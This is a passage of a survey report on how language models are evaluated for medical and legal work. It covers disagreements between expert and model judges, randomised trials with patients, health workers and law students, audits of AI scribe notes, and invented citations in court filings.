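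| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three models identified the missing section. The official rules don't specify how serious such an omission is, and Examiner A considered it fatal, but B and C didn't. Of the 26 models, 22 gave grades in or near B and C's range, and none consistently graded as A did. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the three models.

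High agreement among model judges can therefore mean that they all grade the same way on a point where experts differ. Adding more model judges wouldn't help, because averaging removes only independent errors. Examiner A may be unusually strict, and three answers are too few to show how common A's view is. But a law firm that expects its staff to cite the deciding provision would want A's standard.

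### Leniency, length and family ties

In Afrasyab's study of health conversations with missing information, four model judges and two independent clinicians disagreed about how many of 50 replies dealt properly with the gap. The judges each approved between 66% and 84%, while one clinician approved 52% and the other 70%. Afrasyab concludes that model judges are too permissive. All four were more lenient than the first clinician, but the second clinician's rate falls within their range. Kappa between each judge and a human consensus, which included Afrasyab's own ratings, was only 0.20 to 0.43.

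Model judges may also favour their own company's models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, Afrasyab estimated that this effect gave GPT-5.5 an advantage of about ten percentage points, enough to affect which model looked safest. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest average grade to Gemini 2.0 Flash, also from Google, while lawyers considered an OpenAI model significantly better. That could reflect favouritism or ordinary disagreement between graders. On BenGER, judges from different companies ranked the models in nearly the same order, which suggests that such favouritism had little effect on the rankings there.

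Length may affect model judges more than it affects people. All eight model judges in JudgmentBench recovered the intended order better with comparisons than with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked the intended document 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the lawyers. The intended document was nearly always the longer one, so this gap doesn't show that Claude is the better judge of legal work. Yang and colleagues also tried to predict preferences from surface features alone, such as word count and number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers' preferences and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini's.

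### Calibrating a model judge

Supporters of model judges reply that researchers can calibrate the judges against experts, as Shi and colleagues did for PLawBench. *JHealthBench-L* sets rules for choosing a grader by its agreement with physicians. It also requires a second grader to rank any tested model that comes from the same developer as the first grader.

Calibration works well when the error is constant. If a judge gives every note about ten marks too many, a hospital can have clinicians grade a sample and subtract the difference. Subtracting a constant wouldn't have corrected the Polish results, where GPT-4o's marks were too high by 51, 60 and 77 points and it ranked the top two candidates in the wrong order.

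A judge that works on one kind of text may fail on another. On BenGER, the correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's grades and the blind reviewers' was 0.76 for solutions written by people but 0.64 for those written by models. *BenGER* also tested whether the judge could replace a human reviewer, using the grade from the problem's author as the standard. Allowing for the higher cost of human review, the judge matched or beat three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but none on those written by models. The samples are small, but a benchmark for models has to grade text written by models, so researchers should calibrate the judge on such text.

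Calibrating a judge against experts also passes on the experts' choices. If a team had picked its judge by agreement with the average Thai examiner, it would have chosen one that rejected A's view, and the high agreement figure would not have shown the dispute.

### Which method suits which claim

Comparative judgement by several experts is a good way to show that one model drafts better than another, provided that the experts don't know which model wrote each document and the documents are of similar length. It can't show that either model is good enough, because the experts pick the better note even when both are dangerous.

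Judging whether a model is good enough requires a fixed standard, so graders need a rubric. The rubric should treat serious errors separately, so that a single dangerous omission fails a note, however well written it is. Finer scales don't necessarily help. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), asking experts rating clinical answers to distinguish "agree" from "partially agree" added variability without any benefit.

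Model judges suit large tests with reference answers or easily checked facts, and they can usually rank models that differ widely. Experts should grade at least a sample of the same kind of output to determine how good a model's legal arguments are or how clinically safe its answers are. Researchers should publish each expert's grades separately if the experts disagree because they apply different standards, as the Thai examiners did, since an average of about 5 out of 10 would not reflect any examiner's opinion.

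## Randomised trials with patients, clinicians and lawyers

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a model and compare the results. Those using the model choose what to ask it and whether to believe and act on its answers, so a trial can reveal problems that an exam can't. For example, someone with chest pain may not mention a recent long flight because it seems irrelevant, or may get good advice and ignore it.

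Trials are also slow and expensive. Most test only one or two models, and newer models have usually replaced them by the time the results appear.

### Members of the public

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, on problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out at the cinema. The scenarios include irrelevant details, such as what the student is studying.

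Participants had to choose the health service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Naming any condition on that list counted as correct.

Three groups had to use a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

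| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to its user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average, but fewer than 34.5% of the people using them did, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right service. The control group chose the right service about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the users' odds, which implies a rate of about 47%.

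Some of the trouble came from users leaving out necessary information. This happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more later. Two people with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The advice to lie down was still wrong, because both had described a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are also warning signs.

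Users were also only slightly better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final answers named an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct.

The participants weren't ill, so they may have taken less care than worried patients would. The scoring also favours long lists, because one match is enough and wrong guesses aren't penalised. A model answering alone may list many possibilities, so part of the drop from 95% to 34% could come from users' short answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

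### Whether exams or simulated patients predicted the result

Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. They compared each model's exam score on a topic with its users' results in the matching scenario, which gave 30 pairs. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their score for choosing a service in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores and users' scores were largely uncorrelated.

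This shows that a model's exam score on a topic poorly predicts how well its users will handle that topic. The three models tested are too few to show whether MedQA ranks models correctly. Some topic scores are also very noisy. MedQA had only six questions on tinnitus, so one answer changes that score by about 17 percentage points.

Simulated patients are a cheaper alternative to real ones. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time and choosing the right service 57% of the time. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 pairs of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

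The simulations barely predicted which scenarios real users would find difficult. Where simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing a service, real users scored two to three points higher, with wide margins of error. There was no relationship between simulated and real users' scores on naming medical conditions.

### Breaking down the drop from 95% to 34%

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used Bean and colleagues' data to estimate where the 61 points were lost. They argue that every benchmark relies on assumptions about how people will use a model, and divide these assumptions into two kinds.

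Task assumptions are a benchmark's assumptions about the conversation. It may assume, for example, that users describe their symptoms as a doctor would, or that they put everything in one message. Researchers can check this by collecting real users' messages and seeing whether the model's score changes when it is given them. They can then use those messages to build a better benchmark. Altered exam questions are a rough test of the same kind.

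Outcome assumptions are about what happens after the conversation. Someone relying on a benchmark may assume that users will follow the advice, or that the measured result is a good proxy for the one that matters, such as the patient's health. Testing these assumptions requires data on what people do, not just the model's answers.

If $R_B$ is the benchmark score, $R_D$ is the score in use and $\Gamma_a$ is the change due to assumption *a*, then approximately

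$$R_D - R_B = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Raman and colleagues dropped the assumptions one at a time:

| What they scored | Score | Points lost | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% | | |
| Model's answer to one message in a patient's words | 83% | 12 | Task |
| Model's answers over several messages from a patient | 64% | 19 | Task |
| Real users' final answers | 34% | 30 | Outcome |

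On these figures, better benchmarks could account for about half of the gap. The sizes of the first two losses depend on the order of the steps, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a model would score 90% when doctors gave their description over several messages, and that step came first, the longer conversation would lower the score by only 5 points and the patients' wording would lower it by 26. The combined loss would still be 31 points.

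The even split between task and outcome assumptions also depends on which is counted first. Real users scored 34% where the models had scored 64%, or about 53% as much. If users had also kept 53% of the models' correct answers to a doctor's description, the outcome step, counted first, would account for about 45 points of the drop and leave only 16 for the task assumptions.

The last 30 points are a remainder, because nobody tested an outcome assumption separately. They include correct suggestions that users ignored or misunderstood, and probably some that users believed but didn't write down. They can't include any effect on health, because the trial didn't measure it. The remainder would be 35 points using Bean and colleagues' own count of the models' successes, in which the models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 69% of conversations.

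Raman and colleagues allow researchers to use existing figures for how often patients follow a certain kind of advice, where earlier studies have established them, instead of running a new trial for every benchmark. They also suggest that each benchmark come with a short document, a BenchmarkCard, stating who wrote the questions, whether the questions are complete and who is supposed to make the final decision.

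### Health workers in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice with real patients at two clinics in Kano. The 21 health workers had three-year diplomas, and in public clinics such workers are sometimes the only staff a patient sees. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan, got a language model's comments on it and revised it. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, so the advice never affected care. The physician later rated both plans without knowing which was the revised one.

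Each patient therefore had a plan from before the advice and one from after it, and the study randomised only the order in which the physician read them. The study covered 660 visits, but a software error disrupted the random ordering for the first 169, so the physicians' ratings come from the later visits.

The health workers reported that the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medication fell by 2.5 percentage points, while the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per hundred patients.

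Laboratory results gave a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Research staff offered tests for three common conditions to patients with matching symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. This table shows how many tests each plan included and how many of the known cases those tests would have found:

| Condition | Known cases | Original plans | Revised plans | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
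| Malaria | 15 | 364 tests, 13 cases | 334 tests, 12 cases | 147 tests, 9 cases |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 31 tests, 2 cases | 46 tests, 3 cases | 15 tests, 3 cases |
| Anaemia | 49 | 48 tests, 4 cases | 75 tests, 5 cases | 22 tests, 4 cases |

After receiving the model's advice, the health workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests and 42 more tests for anaemia and urinary tract infection. The extra tests would have found two more cases. The physicians also missed most cases of these two conditions, so they were hard to spot. The revised plans missed one malaria case that the original plans would have caught, because of a health worker's mistake. The model had advised confirming that the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

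Raman and colleagues cite this study as an example of a failed outcome assumption, since the health workers' approval didn't mean they were testing the right patients. Expert review of the written plans could have misled researchers too. Academic doctors read the records of 59 patients, chosen mostly because the physicians had seen large harms or large changes in them. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. For the same patients, the treating physicians saw a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

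Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure. The model often recommended treating it, although its instructions were to give it low priority unless there were signs of serious heart trouble. The academics thought the model's advice would do a lot of good. They may have been right about the long-term risk, or the physicians may have known from talking to the patients that these patients were unlikely to keep up the treatment.

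The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient. GPT-5 classified 53% of them as moving the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Of those, 58% moved the plan closer, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether poor notes were the cause. They replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's and had the model comment again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but its other advice hardly changed. Better patient information, which would fix a task assumption, therefore closed only a small part of the gap.

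### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult with OpenAI as its research partner. The tool checks notes as a clinician types and raises an alert if something looks wrong, so clinicians don't have to prompt it. OpenAI wanted to address what it calls a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them.

An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics linked an AI tool to more complete notes and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether patients did better when clinicians used a nearly identical tool, which ran on GPT-4o. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold three-year diplomas and see patients on their own, to work with or without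 the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the raw difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for instance, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

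The adjusted result is about five fewer failures per thousand patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is quite possible. Failures were rarer than Agweyu and colleagues had expected, which made a small benefit harder to detect. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions.

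Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI. Their ratings of diagnoses and of the completeness of the notes also improved similarly. But specific measures of care, such as correct antibiotic use for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure, showed no clear difference, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. As in Nigeria, the AI's benefit was clearer in the expert reviews than in the other results.

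Officers often didn't follow advice that experts considered good. The experts judged 92% of 1,000 serious alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts thought the officers' response was justified only 28% of the time. If the experts were right, much of the tool's possible benefit was lost because officers didn't fully follow its advice. However, these experts hadn't examined the patients, and in Nigeria, doctors who read records rated the AI more favourably than doctors who had examined the patients.

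Average results can also hide rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says the child would otherwise have gone home. A missed defect like this might not cause a treatment failure within 14 days, so the trial's main outcome could easily miss the benefit of finding it.

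The tool cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents. That saving comes from an analysis Agweyu and colleagues added after the trial, and it doesn't cover the full cost of running the system. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, so there may have been less room for improvement than elsewhere.

### Physicians with more training

Bean and colleagues cite two early studies of physicians using language models. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, using a model didn't improve physicians' clinical reasoning. In the other study, physicians with a model's help did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than physicians without it, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In these cases, a test of the model alone would have overstated how much it helped physicians.

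A later trial by Goh and colleagues had a better result. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a hospital's announcement of the trial, reports that physicians with access to a language model did better than those without it on several patient-care tasks, which involve deciding what to do for a patient as well as diagnosing the problem. They also spent more time on each case, which may explain some of the improvement.

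### Law students and court files

Nearly all participants in the legal trials were students, so the results may not hold for experienced lawyers. The first trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), gave some students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. It had already passed a simulated bar exam, but that evidently didn't mean it would make students' work much better.

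Newer tools helped more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before it answers. In the trial, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or an email to a client. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

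Both tools substantially improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). They raised productivity on five of the six, by 50% to 130% where the gains were statistically significant. An earlier summary of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gives a range of 34% to 140%. The tools did particularly well with persuasive letters and the analysis of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit.

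Students' analysis was deeper when they used o1-preview, but their work also contained some invented material. Those using Vincent AI invented about as much as students working without AI. A law firm might reasonably prefer weaker analysis with fewer invented cases, and a single quality score could hide that trade-off.

A trial from April 2026 used more recent tools. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, the trial is *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, and it involved about 100 students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% and that the recent tools produced better work than earlier models had. Using AI at the start also didn't reduce the students' later understanding of the legal principles.

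In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool built only to help people review default judgments. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can give the debt collector a default judgment, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused.

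The tool checks each requirement and highlights the passages in the court file that support its recommendation. In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest when students had to search many pages for the answer, where those with the tool made up to 62% fewer errors. The students had more time than court staff do, so the tool might help more in a real courthouse.

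How a tool presents its results also seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting the important passages reduced the time they needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone made them neither faster nor better. So a model's summary may not save its reader any time, even if lawyers rate it highly.

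### Whether better exam scores meant more help

None of these trials tested enough models to show whether exam scores predict how much a model helps people. Bean and colleagues' trial comes closest, with three models. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right service 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but users of both models did about as well as the control group. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

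The legal trials suggest that stronger models help more, since quality improved slightly with GPT-4 but substantially with o1-preview and the 2026 tools. The newer models also score higher on exams and reasoning benchmarks. But the trials used different students and tasks, and people may have become better at using AI over the same period. Vincent AI's results also show that searching legal sources can help raise quality, which an exam score for the underlying model wouldn't reflect.

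Exam scores can't explain why trials of the same model had different results. People in the UK who used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming conditions, while clinical officers in Kenya wrote better notes with AI Consult, which used a later version of GPT-4o. The officers had medical training, and AI Consult read their notes directly, so it didn't depend on a patient to decide which symptoms to mention.

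A trial that ranked models by how much they help would have to be very large. Suppose 34% of one model's users name the right condition and 39% of another's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.34 \times 0.66 + 0.39 \times 0.61)}{(0.39 - 0.34)^2} \approx 1{,}450$$

answers for each model. Ten models would require 14,500 answers, about six times as many as Bean and colleagues collected.

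## Records from systems in everyday use

A trial ends after a few months, but a hospital or law firm that adopts an AI system keeps producing records of how the system performs. These records cover ordinary patients and clients, and tasks that nobody has simplified in advance.

### What records can and can't show

Records can reveal mistakes that nobody would think to test for. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic's experience with an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". One cardiology note advised continuing chemotherapy.

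Records also cover enough cases to include rare failures. Suppose an AI scribe invents a drug allergy in one out of every 10,000 notes. A test of 500 notes has about a 5% chance of including such an error, while a million visits would produce about 100, though someone would still have to notice them.

Records can also show drift, a change in performance over time, for example after an update. An exam score applies to one version of a model, and a hospital may not know which version it has. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes and couldn't get a version number for any of them.

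Records can't show what would have happened without the system. If a clinic prescribes fewer antibiotics after adopting an AI tool, the cause may be the tool or the end of winter. Penda Health's trial in Kenya avoided this problem by having some officers work without the tool during the same months. Error rates are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI-drafted notes and in 20% of physicians' own notes on the same visits.

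### Accurate systems that disappoint

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that hospitals should use benchmarks only to shortlist systems, never to justify deploying one. They cite models that topped benchmarks but did badly at related clinical tasks in practice, and others that scored modestly but clearly helped patients. They want more prospective studies, which follow a system forward in time during real use, and policies that reward developers for running these studies.

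The original abstract of *Position* said that benchmarks often reveal very little about whether a system is ready for deployment. The revised abstract says that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" readiness. This stronger claim is right if readiness includes things like whether nurses have time to respond to alerts, because no test of the model alone can measure that.

Raman and colleagues, who attribute the gap between tests and practice to hidden assumptions, call benchmarks necessary but not sufficient. But if systems with modest scores have helped patients, a high score isn't strictly necessary. This is also a problem for Zhang and colleagues, because a hospital that shortlists systems by score will leave out some that would have helped. The hospital may have to accept this if it only has time to try three or four systems.

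The Epic Sepsis Model, used in hundreds of hospitals, estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and alerts staff. It isn't a language model, but it is a well-known example of how a system can test well and still perform poorly on a ward. Elemento writes in *Why Most Clinical AI Models Fail to Reach Real-World Practice* that an outside evaluation found the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising false alerts on 18% of patients.

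A second version had a higher AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* cites a 2026 study at several hospitals that found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. But only 13% to 26% of the alerts were correct, so staff had to respond to between four and eight alerts for each real case.

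Both results can be true because sepsis is uncommon. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis, and a system that catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. It raises 40 correct alerts and about 143 false ones, so 22% are correct. If half the patients had sepsis, 84% of the same system's alerts would be correct. A test set with many sepsis cases would therefore make the alerts look far more trustworthy than they are on a ward. (Eight alerts per case might still be worthwhile if they save lives, but finding that out requires a comparison group.)

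Researchers seldom follow systems for long after deployment. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) cites a review in which 83% of evaluations of AI agents measured technical correctness and 5% measured behaviour over time. The review also describes systems that were 90–95% accurate in controlled tests but had limited uptake and almost no effect on how people worked.

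### How much of a draft doctors keep

The largest record of AI-drafted notes comes from a company that sells the software. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, report on more than a million visits in 13 specialties, for which their company, Knowtex, drafted the notes. They measure "effort reduction", the share of the draft that the clinician keeps:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{words of the draft kept in the signed note}}{\text{words in the draft}}$$

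The measure counts tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and ignores changes to formatting. The overall figure was 97.99%, ranging from 96.8% in primary care and psychology to 98.9% in nephrology. Including formatting changes would lower the overall figure to no lower than 95.7%.

A doctor may leave a note unedited because it is correct or because they didn't read it. Kang and Zhang acknowledge this and propose timing each review, since a doctor who signs a long note after two seconds can't have checked it. They don't publish any review times. Knowtex also checks a sample of signed notes for factual errors but doesn't publish the results.

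The measure also doesn't account for omissions. If a scribe drafts 300 words, and the doctor keeps them all and adds 50 words about chest pain that the scribe left out, effort reduction is still 100%. Kang and Zhang measure completeness separately, but they withhold those figures too, along with the share of drafts that doctors eventually signed and how much effort reduction varied across visits. If all notes were the same length, an average of 98% could mean that doctors cut 2% of every note, or that they kept 49 notes out of 50 whole and rewrote the other one entirely.

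Some of the text that doctors kept may not have needed any AI skill. Kang and Zhang say readers can't tell from the published figures how much of it is standard template text. Each draft also draws on the previous visit's signed note, so it repeats some material that doctors may not reread. Knowtex trains its system on doctors' corrections, which means it trains for the same measure it reports. This should mostly make the notes better, but it could also reward plausible errors that doctors don't notice.

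Even when doctors correct an error, the number of words they change is a poor guide to its importance. Word-overlap scores have the same weakness. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) points out that an invented normal examination finding barely changes them.

### Audits of AI-drafted notes

Most studies of scribes in use have measured doctors' time and burnout rather than the accuracy of the notes, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). An exception is Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and checked 356 of their own drafts for errors:

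| Type of error | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
| Invented something | 11.5% |
| Included something by mistake or attributed it to the wrong person | 9.3% |
| Risked unfair treatment of a group of patients | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems. In 5.3%, the physician found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when the plan didn't include aspirin. The physicians were volunteers who judged their own notes, usually from memory a few hours later, so they may have missed some errors.

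The vendor also supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. The typical physician's edits, including additions, came to 9% of the words, and 14.9% of the notes had no edits. If nobody had read the unedited notes, and they had serious errors as often as the others, about 0.8% of all notes (0.149 × 0.053), or about 60 of the 7,545, would have gone into the record with a serious error and no edits. If the physicians had read every note carefully, there would be none. The editing data don't show how carefully the physicians read the notes.

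The audit also suggests that how much doctors edit a draft is a poor measure of its quality. The ear, nose and throat doctors reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they typically changed 34% of the words. Family doctors typically changed 8%, although some of their drafts had serious errors. The ear, nose and throat figures show that doctors also edit for style, though they come from only three doctors and 21 edited notes.

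Fox and colleagues compared three products by giving them the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, none with real patients. AI reviewers then looked for errors in the 565 notes. Two models had to reject any suspected error if they could defend doing so. Of 5,898 suspected errors, 618 remained, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one of these. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, where no examination could have happened.

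Clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors they checked. But one of them considered nine of the rejected errors genuine, so the strict standard probably misses real mistakes. Between 28% and 97% of a sample of the notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A scribe's error rate therefore means little without the instructions the reviewers followed. The two audits do roughly agree on omissions, which Fox and colleagues found in 15.4% of notes.

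Buyers don't always give accuracy much weight. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province's purchasing agency tested AI scribes on two simulated recordings before approving 20 vendors. Twelve of the 20 products wrote down a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine invented information. Accuracy made up only 4% of a vendor's score, so a vendor could score zero on it and still be approved. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers choose carefully and people review the notes, but Ontario didn't require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed them.

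### Invented citations in court filings

In law, the best-known records are of court filings that cite cases an AI system made up. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of similar decisions from around the world. It had about 90 entries in spring 2025 (Mukunda, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, 2026) and 712 by late December (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

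Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but large firms make the same mistake. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion in the case of Prince Global Holdings. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the motion contained made-up or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities. The firm had rules and training on the use of AI, but its staff hadn't followed them, and a second review also missed the errors. An opponent without a lawyer might have missed them too, but the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

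These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and the public prepare with AI. The number of cases in the database is roughly

$$C = N \times p \times d$$

where *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *p* is the share that contain invented material, and *d* is the chance that a court notices it and writes about it. The database supplies only *C*. If there were a million such filings and courts caught every invented citation, 2,184 cases would mean an error rate of about 0.2%. If courts caught one in ten, it would be about 2%. With ten million filings, both rates would be ten times lower.

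For the same reason, the rising count doesn't show that AI systems are getting worse. If four times as many people use AI and the error rate halves, the count still doubles. Use seems to be growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges have probably become quicker to spot invented cases, which would also raise the count.

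With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and states that the database doesn't cover all fake citations. The database also can't cover weak arguments built on real cases, though these may harm clients just as much.

A test has a known number of questions, so researchers can calculate an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates are for the tools' answers to the researchers' questions, and fewer invented citations should reach a court if lawyers check the answers first.

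### Matching records to benchmark scores

*KnowBench*, the UC Davis audit and Charlotin's database don't compare a system's results in use with its benchmark score. Kang and Zhang stress that their figure describes Knowtex's whole product, including the software that adapts drafts to each clinician, not the underlying model. The court records usually don't show which model was responsible. Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, only four named a tool, and one of those read "Claude or ChatGPT". None gave a model version.

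The review that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite comes closer because it compares systems' accuracy in tests with what happened after deployment. It shows that some accurate systems had little effect, but not whether more accurate systems tended to do better.

A group of clinics could compare error rates by running the same scribe software on several different models, recording the versions, and having clinicians check a random sample of drafts from each. Suppose one model makes serious errors in 5.3% of drafts, as at UC Davis, and another in 3%. The clinics would need to check about 1,200 drafts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Physicians at UC Davis typically took 38 seconds to fill in the error form, so the forms would take about 13 hours per model, plus the time to read the notes.

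## What medical and legal regulators accept as evidence

Under the published rules of regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain, passing an exam is not enough for a language model to be allowed to treat patients or advise clients. The regulators don't forbid companies from submitting benchmark scores.

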